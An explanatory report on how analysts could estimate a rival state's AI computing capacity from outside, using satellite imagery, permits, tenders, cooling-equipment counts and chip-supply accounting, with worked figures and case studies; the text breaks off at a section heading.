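# Monitoring a rival's AI compute without its cooperation

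## What an outside observer is trying to measure

Modern AI systems run on specialized chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centers. Training the largest models takes so many chips in one place that most proposals for international agreements on AI start with the hardware. States would declare how many AI chips they hold and where, and inspectors would check the declarations. When no such agreement exists, or one has broken down, the state being monitored (the host) lets no one in. The observer, which may be a rival government or independent analysts, has to estimate from outside how much computing power the host has and what the host does with it.

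A working regime could end if the host withdrew from the agreement, expelled the inspectors in a crisis, or stopped reporting after an attack on its data centers, since an attacker could use the declared addresses to choose targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues mention this risk of attack in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and think states could accept it, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A host that has just lost a data center may disagree. All of this is hypothetical for now, because no agreement in force in 2026 obliges a state to declare its AI data centers. Analysts who estimate Chinese computing power, for example, already work without declarations.

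### What ends with the host's cooperation

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a regime that states could set up without new technology. Each country reports where its data centers are, counts the AI chips in them and keeps a registry up to date. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, while cameras and perimeter controls guard against removals between visits. Baker and colleagues add declarations about use, covering training code, data and records of how heavily the hardware was used, so that a verifier can check whether the declared work accounts for the site's capacity. An outside observer has only weaker substitutes for most of these measures.

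| Source that ends | What it established | Nearest substitute from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Declared list of data centers | Where the chips are | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
| Chip registry and serial numbers | How many chips the host has, and of which type | Production figures, customs data |
| Site visits and sample counts | Whether the declared chips are really there | Estimates from a site's cooling equipment and power supply |
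| Cameras and perimeter controls | Whether chips leave the site | Repeated images, which show buildings and vehicles but no chips |
| Usage logs and reruns of declared work | What the chips computed | Intercepted communications, insiders |

An observer that has kept the host's last inventory has a dated list of sites and chips, which will be its best source for a while. The list becomes less accurate as the host buys, retires and moves equipment. Chips that leave a listed site are hard to find again because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, they have no notable physical attributes and look much like other computers from a distance.

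### Compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

People in the field use "compute" for both hardware and the number of operations it performs. AI compute, more narrowly, is the processing capacity of chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. It excludes any ordinary computing done in the same building. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes data center corridors lined with dozens or hundreds of racks, each holding several dozen computers along with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries.

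A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Chips process a very large body of text or other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Analysts measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles public data on AI models, chips and data centers, the largest known run as of July 2026 was the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

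A host will own chips of many makes and ages, so observers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the compute of one Nvidia H100. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-center database, is a single division:

H100e = peak FLOP per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists a figure twice as high, which applies only to calculations where the chip can skip over zeros. Epoch halves it because, to its knowledge, most leading training runs do not work that way.

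H100e hides some differences in performance. Chips work more slowly on longer, more precise numbers, and an H100 does roughly half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used 16-bit speeds for that monthly figure to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. H100e also leaves out a chip's memory and the links between chips. An index announced in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 includes both when comparing hardware for inference, the running of finished models. Two hosts with equal H100e totals may therefore get rather different performance from their chips.

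### One training run, worked through

The time a run takes follows from its size and the speed of the cluster:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Memory bottlenecks and network delays hold it to around 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models. At 40 percent, a cluster of 100,000 H100e performs 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and would need 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days, for a run the size of Grok 4's. The same run would take 97 days at 30 percent and 58 days at 50 percent. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need two years at 40 percent, and by then the leading runs would be some 25 times larger if Epoch's growth rate held.

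Electricity is the other quantity an observer can hope to measure. IT power is what the computers in a data center draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add a fifth. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). By Epoch's figures, the rest of each server multiplies that by 1.82, and IT equipment outside the AI servers by a further 1.14, for an IT power of about 145 MW. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so the whole facility would draw 174 to 203 MW. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s consumes 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 181 MW. The Institute for Progress compares 100 MW to the power used by 75,000 homes, so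 181 MW is equivalent to about 135,000 homes.

Those megawatts are for the H100, which newer chips have overtaken. Speed per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.26 a year, according to the trend in Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide for its separate data on GPU clusters. At that rate, chips three years newer would deliver the same 100,000 H100e with half the power, while a host confined to less efficient chips would need more. An observer who knows a site's power but not its chips can therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of two, even with no other error.

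### Where, how many, whether running, and what for

An observer wants to know where the rival's chips are, how many there are, whether they are running and what they compute. The evidence for each of these differs in kind and quality.

A large site's location is the easiest thing to establish. A 180 MW data center is an industrial plant with its own substation and rows of cooling units, and satellites pass over it regularly. Epoch estimated that the sites in its database held 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Those sites were mostly American, and Epoch had the help of permits and company announcements that a secretive host would not publish. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites find data centers reliably above about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100e (a rounder and lower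 figure than Epoch's overheads would give). Below that, the cooling equipment starts to resemble the rooftop units of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and the paper warns that intelligence agencies may do better.

An observer can estimate the number of chips by adding up what the host has made and bought, or by inferring the contents of each known site from its power supply or cooling equipment. Both methods give ranges, and the observer doesn't need to see a chip to use them.

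The main outward sign that chips are running is heat, because a computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims that its images reveal whether all of a facility is active or only certain sections, and which substations and cooling systems are under load. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports on one such image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The site draws 700 MW, several times the power of the cluster in the example above, but it is a cryptocurrency mine, so heat can show that machines are on without showing what kind they are.

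An outside observer mostly cannot measure what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. Electricity use offers one partial clue. Chips that train a model together work in step, so their consumption rises and falls together. SemiAnalysis reproduces a Google Cloud chart in which the load of an AI data center swings by about 15 MW, against 1.5 MW for an ordinary cloud data center. An observer able to record those swings could tell the two apart, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could classify a site's work when a well-equipped state is trying to disguise it. To learn the size of the run, its purpose or the abilities of the finished model, the observer would need intercepted messages or someone on the inside.

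Locating chips doesn't reveal how they are used, so the host can conceal a training run in two ways. It can put chips at sites the observer hasn't identified as AI data centers, which is hidden compute, or run a secret job on chips at a known site, which is undisclosed use. Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point of the monitoring, since a rational violator will look for that point and exploit it. If that is right, an observer who found every large data center in the country would still need a way to detect undisclosed use at those sites.

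### National technical means

In arms control, the satellites, sensors and interception systems that a state operates itself, without help from the state it watches, are called national technical means. Governments came to rely on them partly because they could not agree on anything more intrusive. In the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, according to the online defense and strategy magazine War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks.

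Missile silos suited the method better because they are large, fixed and visible from above. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 put the practice into law. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to verify compliance with its own national technical means, and not to interfere with the other's or use deliberate concealment against them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that commitments similar to those in START, the later treaties on strategic arms, would make remote sensing more effective for AI too. But such commitments are a form of cooperation, and if the agreement collapses, the host is no longer bound not to blind or deceive the observer's satellites.

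Wasil and colleagues extend the term to cover whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, arguing that a state can use all of these with little or no access. Some of this work no longer requires a state. They cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial satellite images to show new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

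AI data centers are an awkward target compared with earlier ones. They are as conspicuous as missile silos, but a silo has one purpose, while a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, according to the article in War on the Rocks.

### The observer's balance

No observer can search every building in a large country. It can, however, work from the supply of chips and see what is missing:

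unexplained remainder = chips the host could have − chips located

The chips the host could have are those it made, imported or smuggled in, less those it has scrapped. The chips located are the sum of the estimates for all identified sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centers. They have a regime with inspectors in mind, but two of their reasons also apply to an outside observer. First, a handful of firms make the chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers, few of which hold any. Second, advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, make large training runs less dependent on large buildings.

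Koopmanschap and Barten do a version of this subtraction for the whole world. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

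The bound depends on counting a chip as found once its owner is known. That is generous when the host is uncooperative, because knowing the owner doesn't reveal where the chip is, and the owner may take orders from the host. If only chips at identified facilities count as found, the same data leave about 17 million chips unfound, since those facilities housed 15 percent of the total. (Epoch's 46 percent is a later figure and measures compute, not chips. Its database also favors new sites, which tend to have faster chips.) An observer monitoring a single host would do the calculation for that country alone, where there may be even fewer identified sites.

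Subtracting one estimate from another does not cancel their errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer estimates a host's total at 1,000,000 H100e, give or take 200,000, and the amount located at 700,000, give or take 150,000. The remainder is 300,000. If the two errors are independent, its margin of error is 250,000, so the true figure could be 50,000 or 550,000. The missing chips are not necessarily all secret. Some may be warehouse spares, some may be in university clusters too small for satellites to pick up, and some may not exist if the observer overestimated the host's production.

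## Finding data centers in satellite images and public records

Analysts usually start the search for an unknown data center with documents. Epoch AI learns of the sites in its database from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then checks satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. High-resolution images of an entire country would be expensive, and almost none of the buildings in them would be data centers. Analysts therefore use cheap evidence to narrow a large area down to a few addresses, then buy high-resolution images of those.

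### Leads

Epoch's analysts found an Amazon site in Mississippi after learning from the New York Times that the company had data centers in the state and reading that some were in Madison County. They searched the county in Google Earth, noticed a large patch of newly cleared land and zoomed in on some buildings that might be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon site in Indiana that they had identified earlier. This worked because they had only one county to search and Amazon builds its data centers to a similar design. The analysts have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center nearby in New Albany, Ohio.

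In the United States, permits are among the best leads. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and operators normally need an air quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. The application may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, and many local governments put these files online. Companies that serve a site may also reveal information about it. A construction company has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and MISO, a grid operator, has reported large new loads that turned out to be data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest also using suppliers' public statements and private paperwork to find data centers, since each one needs many specialized components besides its chips.

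Chinese documents have also revealed sites. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 data center projects. By June 2025, at least seven of them were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, and one compound backed by the Xinjiang government accounted for about 70 percent of the computing power involved. The companies hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China at the time.

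A tender shows where someone plans to build and which chips they want. American officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, and people who knew the black market doubted that any network could smuggle in more than 100,000. An observer who included the 115,000 chips sought in these documents in its estimate of Chinese compute would be counting chips that the buyers may not have obtained.

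Official plans can narrow the search further. China has designated eight regions as national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze delta. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that more than half of China's data center projects are in the north and northwest, where land and electricity are cheap, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. The central government now has to approve large projects before construction starts. An observer with limited money would search those regions first, but would miss sites built outside them.

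### What each kind of image shows

Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, supplies free and frequent images with pixels 10 meters across. The main building of a very large data center, at 120,000 square meters, fills about 1,200 pixels, enough to show when the land is cleared, where the walls stand and when the roof is added. A building of 2,000 square meters fills only 20, too few to show much detail.

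Clearing land changes its color in a way that a computer can measure. Healthy plants absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, and analysts combine the two into an index, the NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The vegetation index falls when bulldozers clear a field. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov applied it to Sentinel-2 images and found a detectable break from construction at nineteen sites. At fourteen the index fell by at least 0.15, with a median loss of 0.35, and the loss stayed within the site's footprint. Janosov knew the locations beforehand, so the study shows that the index can detect construction at known sites, but not how well it would work for finding unknown ones. In the deserts of Xinjiang, where there is little vegetation, an observer would need a different measure of change.

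Software can do the first search of a large area for construction sites. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab led the development of a worldwide dataset of heavy construction sites, annotated over time, for training and testing such software. The software also flags warehouses, factories and housing estates, so the observer needs sharper images to pick out the data centers.

According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, recognizing the main features of a large site requires a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. Epoch prefers 30 centimeters or better, which is sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

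| Images | Pixel size | Cost | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Free | Land clearing, outlines of large buildings, roofs |
| Google Earth | Varies, not displayed | Free, but the user can't choose the date | Buildings, substations, rows of equipment |
| Commercial satellites | About 50 cm | From about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer | Data halls, generators, cooling towers |
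| Commercial satellites, sharpest images | 30 cm or less | Recent images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each | Small fans on individual chillers |
| Aircraft and drones | Centimeters | A flight over or near the site | Turbines and cooling equipment from the side |

The steps come in this order because of these prices. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging all of it once at $15 per square kilometer would cost $144 million, and the observer would have to repeat this to catch new construction. Governments with their own satellites don't pay by the square kilometer, but their analysts' time is also limited.

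Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together in sharp satellite images. Cooling towers are blocks with a few very large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers covered in small fans. Backup generators stand in rows along the building and have no fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Thermal images can also show whether the machines are running.

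The visible signs of a data center vary by country. An American substation is usually an open gray lot with transformers and cables. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out, and operators in the United Arab Emirates may put theirs indoors because of the heat. An analyst or computer program trained only on American sites could miss a Chinese data center because its substation is hidden. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but according to Epoch it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become rarer as chips get hotter.

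An observer who correctly identifies a data center may still not know what it contains. Scher and Thiergart consider satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Knowing who owns the building and when it was built helps somewhat, since recent sites with dense cooling are more likely to hold AI chips, but the observer must again rely on documents for the owner and construction date.

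### Why small sites stop standing out

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts buildings in satellite images into data centers and others. It is the best public test of how small a data center satellites can pick out. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four below that, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

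The account does not give the number of large sites in the sample or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. Four small sites is also a very small sample, since a classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the classifier's true size limit could be anywhere in that range. Someone already knew the location of every site in such a sample, which may make these sites easier to find than average.

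Koopmanschap and Barten make their better argument for a limit near 10 MW by comparing cooling equipment at three sizes, each a tenth of the one before.

A data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (10,000 H100e) gives off about 10 MW of heat, by one estimate. It sheds that heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

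Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data center, the size needed for 1,000 H100e, use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, like those of many ordinary buildings. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19 percent of the floor space, so a chiller on a mid-sized building is not unusual.

An installation of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Similar units are on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

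Better images would not help much with the last two, because the equipment is the same. Aircraft can photograph a site from closer and from the side, but their images still show only the exterior, and a host can close its airspace. Sites will also shrink as chips become more efficient, though those of a host limited to less efficient chips will be easier to spot. All of this assumes that the operator does not try to disguise the building.

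### False alarms across a whole country

Recognizing a data center among a few hundred test images is much easier than finding one among all the buildings of a large country. The analyst at the Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find even the largest sites from scratch, because their buildings may look too generic, and regards automatic detection as mostly conceptual for now. The analyst could be right despite Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW, because that score counts only the data centers that the program missed and leaves out the other buildings that it would flag by mistake.

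The arithmetic depends on how rare data centers are. Suppose the observer examines a country with D data centers above the size it cares about and N other buildings. Its method flags a share t of the data centers and, by mistake, a share f of the other buildings. Then

share of flagged buildings that are data centers = tD ÷ (tD + fN)

A hypothetical country has 300 data centers above 10 MW and a million other large buildings, and a method finds all 300 data centers (t = 1).

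| Other buildings flagged by mistake (f) | False alarms | Flagged buildings that are data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 23 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 75 percent |

A method that classifies 99 in 100 buildings correctly would still leave the observer with 10,300 addresses, of which 10,000 are hospitals, cold stores and factories. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though they think this is an undercount that leaves out Chinese sites in particular.

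Sharper images of the flagged buildings would let an analyst rule out many of the false matches. At $500 each, 10,300 images would cost a little over $5 million, a small fraction of the price of a national sweep. If the analyst kept 95 percent of the real data centers and dismissed 99 percent of the rest, 285 real ones and 100 false ones would remain. That calculation assumes that the program's mistakes and the analyst's are unrelated. In practice, both may mistake a factory with a row of large chillers for a data center. A different type of evidence, such as a tender or a substation too large for the declared business, is therefore more useful than another overhead image.

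The observer can also reduce false alarms by searching fewer buildings. If it looked only at those built in the past three years in China's computing hubs, it might have 20,000 to examine, and an error rate of 1 in 100 would produce 200 false alarms. But it would miss any site in an older factory outside the hubs. A host that wanted to hide a cluster would know this, so the approach works better for counting a rival's ordinary data centers than for finding secret ones.

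Lowering the size limit makes data centers harder to pick out by their cooling equipment. In a country with five million commercial buildings that used cooling equipment at American rates, about 150,000 would have central chillers and more than two million would have packaged air-conditioning units, too many for an observer to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, the size of their 100 H100e container. If the country had 5,000 of these, about one in 430 buildings with a packaged unit would be a data center, and most of those data centers would contain no AI chips.

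### How much Epoch has found

Epoch's database is the largest public effort of this kind for AI, and its coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it had 13 sites, with chips equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s (PurePC, *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*). Epoch estimated that these sites held 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). In late November 2026 the database had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, and by December 3 its coverage had reached the 46 percent given earlier.

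It would be a mistake to assume that the other 54 percent is hidden. Jacobs made a similar mistake in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, writing that a hidden subset of obscure sites accounted for roughly 15 percent of AI compute, when 15 percent was the share that Epoch had found.

The remainder consists mostly of places where Epoch hasn't looked. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, includes few that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States, though it sets a lower size requirement elsewhere to compensate. It warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. A company renting out 40 MW from a business park in Frankfurt, for example, would be missing from the database even if it operated openly. The sites that Epoch added during 2026 hadn't been secret either. Some had not yet opened,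 and for others nobody had yet worked through the permits.

The 46 percent figure is also uncertain because Epoch gets it by dividing its estimate of the compute at known sites by its estimate of all the AI compute sold, and both could be off. The 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the known sites could be missing anywhere from 21 to 70 percent of the total. The worldwide figure also doesn't show how much of any particular country's compute Epoch has found. For an observer watching China, the share of Chinese compute matters most, and it could be much lower than 46 percent because Epoch's sites are mostly American.

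The figure also doesn't rule out hidden sites. An observer would learn more from a list of the regions and building sizes it had searched, with the number of flagged buildings still unexplained. Finding no further sites in a province would be evidence that none exist there if the observer had checked and accounted for every large new building, but not if no one had examined the province.

### Following a site as it is built

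Construction is the best time to watch a data center because the site changes from month to month. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the operator plans. After the opening, there is little to see except vehicles, which show only that staff are on site. The analyst at the Federation of American Scientists divides construction into stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. An observer who knows the stage can estimate when the data center will open.

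The study applies this to a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced as a 100 MW site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards. Khazna reported breaking ground on October 15, 2024. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a road, so Khazna's claim was true.

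Satellite images appear to contradict Khazna's statement on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east. In August the steel was still only nearing completion, and the eastern end had none. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the completion of an initial phase to December 2026. Large data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the original date was ambitious.

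An observer who relied on Khazna's announcements would have counted 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early, though the announcements did show the analyst where in Ajman to look. Companies can also mislead without saying anything false. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* mentions that very large sites open in stages, which companies don't always explain when they announce the final size.

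The study compared images with public records for xAI's Colossus, a data center already operating in Memphis, Tennessee. The city's utility had published an aerial picture that labeled an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The analyst noticed a third substation about the size of the planned one and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility later announced a further 150 MW, which matched the estimate. The analyst could not have estimated the third substation's capacity from its size without the utility's figure for the planned one.

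The records at Memphis also helped check whether xAI was following its permits. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in April 2025, photographs from a flight chartered for this check showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The April photographs revealed the violation only when someone compared the number of turbines with the permit.

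Galaxy Campus, in the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, shows how quickly a Chinese data center can be built. In July 2025 the site was farmland with a small village, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which summarizes a satellite investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit. About 15 months later the first phase was in use, covering 45 hectares, with a main computing building of 120,000 square meters of floor area. An observer who checked the area once a year could have seen fields in one image and a nearly finished data center in the next, whereas clear monthly images would have given about 15 chances to notice the construction.

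The published figures for the campus agree less well than the pictures.

| Source | State of the first phase | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| Envision (2026), the developer, on August 6 | Commissioned | Over 2 gigawatts, up to one million AI chips |
| SemiAnalysis, after a visit in September, as told in Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* | 120 MW built in under a year | 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027 |
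| Al Jazeera's investigation | About 200 MW, delivered to customers in late October | Over 2 gigawatts |

Some of the differences may come from definitions. The 800 MW figure is for a specific date and the 2 gigawatt figure is not, and a developer can commission a building before its customers move in. If 120 MW is the power of the computers and 200 MW that of the whole facility, the overhead would be 67 percent, well above the 20 to 40 percent that Epoch normally assumes, so that distinction doesn't quite explain the gap. Satellite images could show when the roof went on and how many cooling units were in place, but not how many of the million chips had arrived. Al Jazeera reported that the real capacity depends on the supply of advanced chips and power.

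An analyst who counts chillers, as is done for American data centers, could also underestimate Galaxy. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, and the campus has no conventional central chiller plant, though the heat still has to leave the building somewhere.

Envision announced Galaxy in an English press release, and Huawei announced its Horinger campus before satellite images confirmed it, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* recounts. These two large Chinese examples show that it is hard for an owner to misrepresent the progress of a known site, but they did not test whether an observer could find an unannounced one.

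### When records and images disappear

A host country that stops declaring its data centers can also stop publishing the records that reveal them. In its Xinjiang investigation, Bloomberg learned from approvals and tenders how many projects there were, how much of the computing power belonged to one compound, and which chips the companies wanted. It learned most of this before the buildings existed. Satellite images would eventually have shown construction at the same sites, but with much less warning and without identifying the chips. The government would still hold many records internally, including, in China's case, the central approvals for large projects, but a rival would need spies to get them.

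Closing public records would also hurt the host state, because companies use tenders to find suppliers and local governments use announcements to attract investors. Withholding records for only a few sensitive sites would be easier. It would also be hard to notice, because an observer would still see hundreds of ordinary tenders.

The supply of satellite images also depends on governments. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Californian company Planet Labs told its customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. It was complying with a request the United States government had made to all satellite imagery providers, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Planet had previously delayed such images by 14 days, and the new restriction covered images taken since March 9. *US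 request prompts Planet Labs to withhold Iran war images*, by Sharma and Clark, describes the government's request as voluntary. Planet expected to keep the restriction until the conflict ended. Its competitor Vantor limited who could use its images of the conflict but denied that the government had asked it to, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

A two-week delay in releasing images is a nuisance for someone following construction, but an indefinite hold is a serious loss. Foundations are visible for only a few months before a roof covers them, so later images can't replace the ones withheld. Ajman lies across the Gulf from Iran, so an analyst continuing that series with Planet's images may well have run into the restriction. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay was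 enough to stop adversaries from using the pictures for targeting, and that he saw little reason for the longer one.

This loss mostly affects independent analysts, since governments with reconnaissance satellites still have their own images. Analysts can still use Sentinel-2, which Washington doesn't control, but its pixels are too coarse to show cooling units. Chinese companies filled much of the gap over the Middle East. Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort* reports that China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites in orbit, second only to the United States, and that one of them takes pictures as sharp as Vantor's. The article also describes the line between private companies and the state in China as blurry, so analysts would be unwise to depend on a Chinese supplier for images of data centers that Beijing would rather not show.

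China can monitor American data centers much more easily than the United States can monitor China's. Both countries can photograph each other's buildings. In June 2026 Changguang Satellite, which operates the large Jilin-1 constellation and was under American sanctions, posted detailed pictures of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple in California. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, quotes a spokesman who called the pictures routine. China's advantage is that its analysts can also read American air quality permits, tax agreements and utility statements, or start with Epoch's map, which lists 14 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

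American records have gaps too, because state and local disclosure rules differ, some developers work through shell companies, and contracts often keep tenants' names secret. But an American analyst searching Inner Mongolia still has far less to start from than a Chinese analyst searching the United States. The United States could reduce the difference by closing its permit files, but that would hurt the residents who use them. In Memphis, for example, a public permit set a limit of 15 turbines, and without it, photographs of 35 turbines could not have shown that the number was over the limit.

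## Estimating a site's power and computing capacity

The cooling equipment outside a data center is the best clue to the computers inside. A site must remove heat as fast as its machines produce it, so its cooling capacity limits how much power the computers can draw, and the power limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI publishes the formulas and error figures for its version of this calculation, so outsiders can check it against permits and other records.

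### From fans to chips

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling in a sharp satellite image. Cooling towers evaporate water and remove far more heat per fan than air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils filled with refrigerant. The analyst then counts the units and records each one's floor space, number of fans and fan diameter. Epoch examined the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that these features correlate strongly with the heat a unit can remove. It uses one statistical model for chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers.

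Small errors in measuring a cooling tower's fans lead to larger errors in the estimate of the heat it removes. A fan 5.5 meters across covers about 18 pixels in an image with 30-centimeter pixels and 11 pixels in an image with 50-centimeter pixels. If the heat removed is proportional to the fan's area, misjudging the diameter by one pixel changes the estimate by about 11 percent in the sharper image and 19 percent in the other.

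The next formula converts cooling capacity into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. It is between 1 and the facility's peak PUE.

The analyst then divides by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

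number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads are multipliers that account for power used by the rest of the server and by equipment outside the AI servers. With both included, an H100 needs 1.45 kW, so a building with 79 MW of IT power could run about 54,000 H100s. For servers from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch uses a combined overhead of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia design.

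Multiplying the number of chips by the H100e of each one gives the site's compute. The last two steps both require knowing the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. When a company has announced its chips, Epoch uses the announcement and treats the result as more reliable than one based on cooling. Otherwise, it works out who owns the chips and which chips that owner had recently been buying, assuming three months between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia's B200 chips.

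### A check against a permit in Omaha

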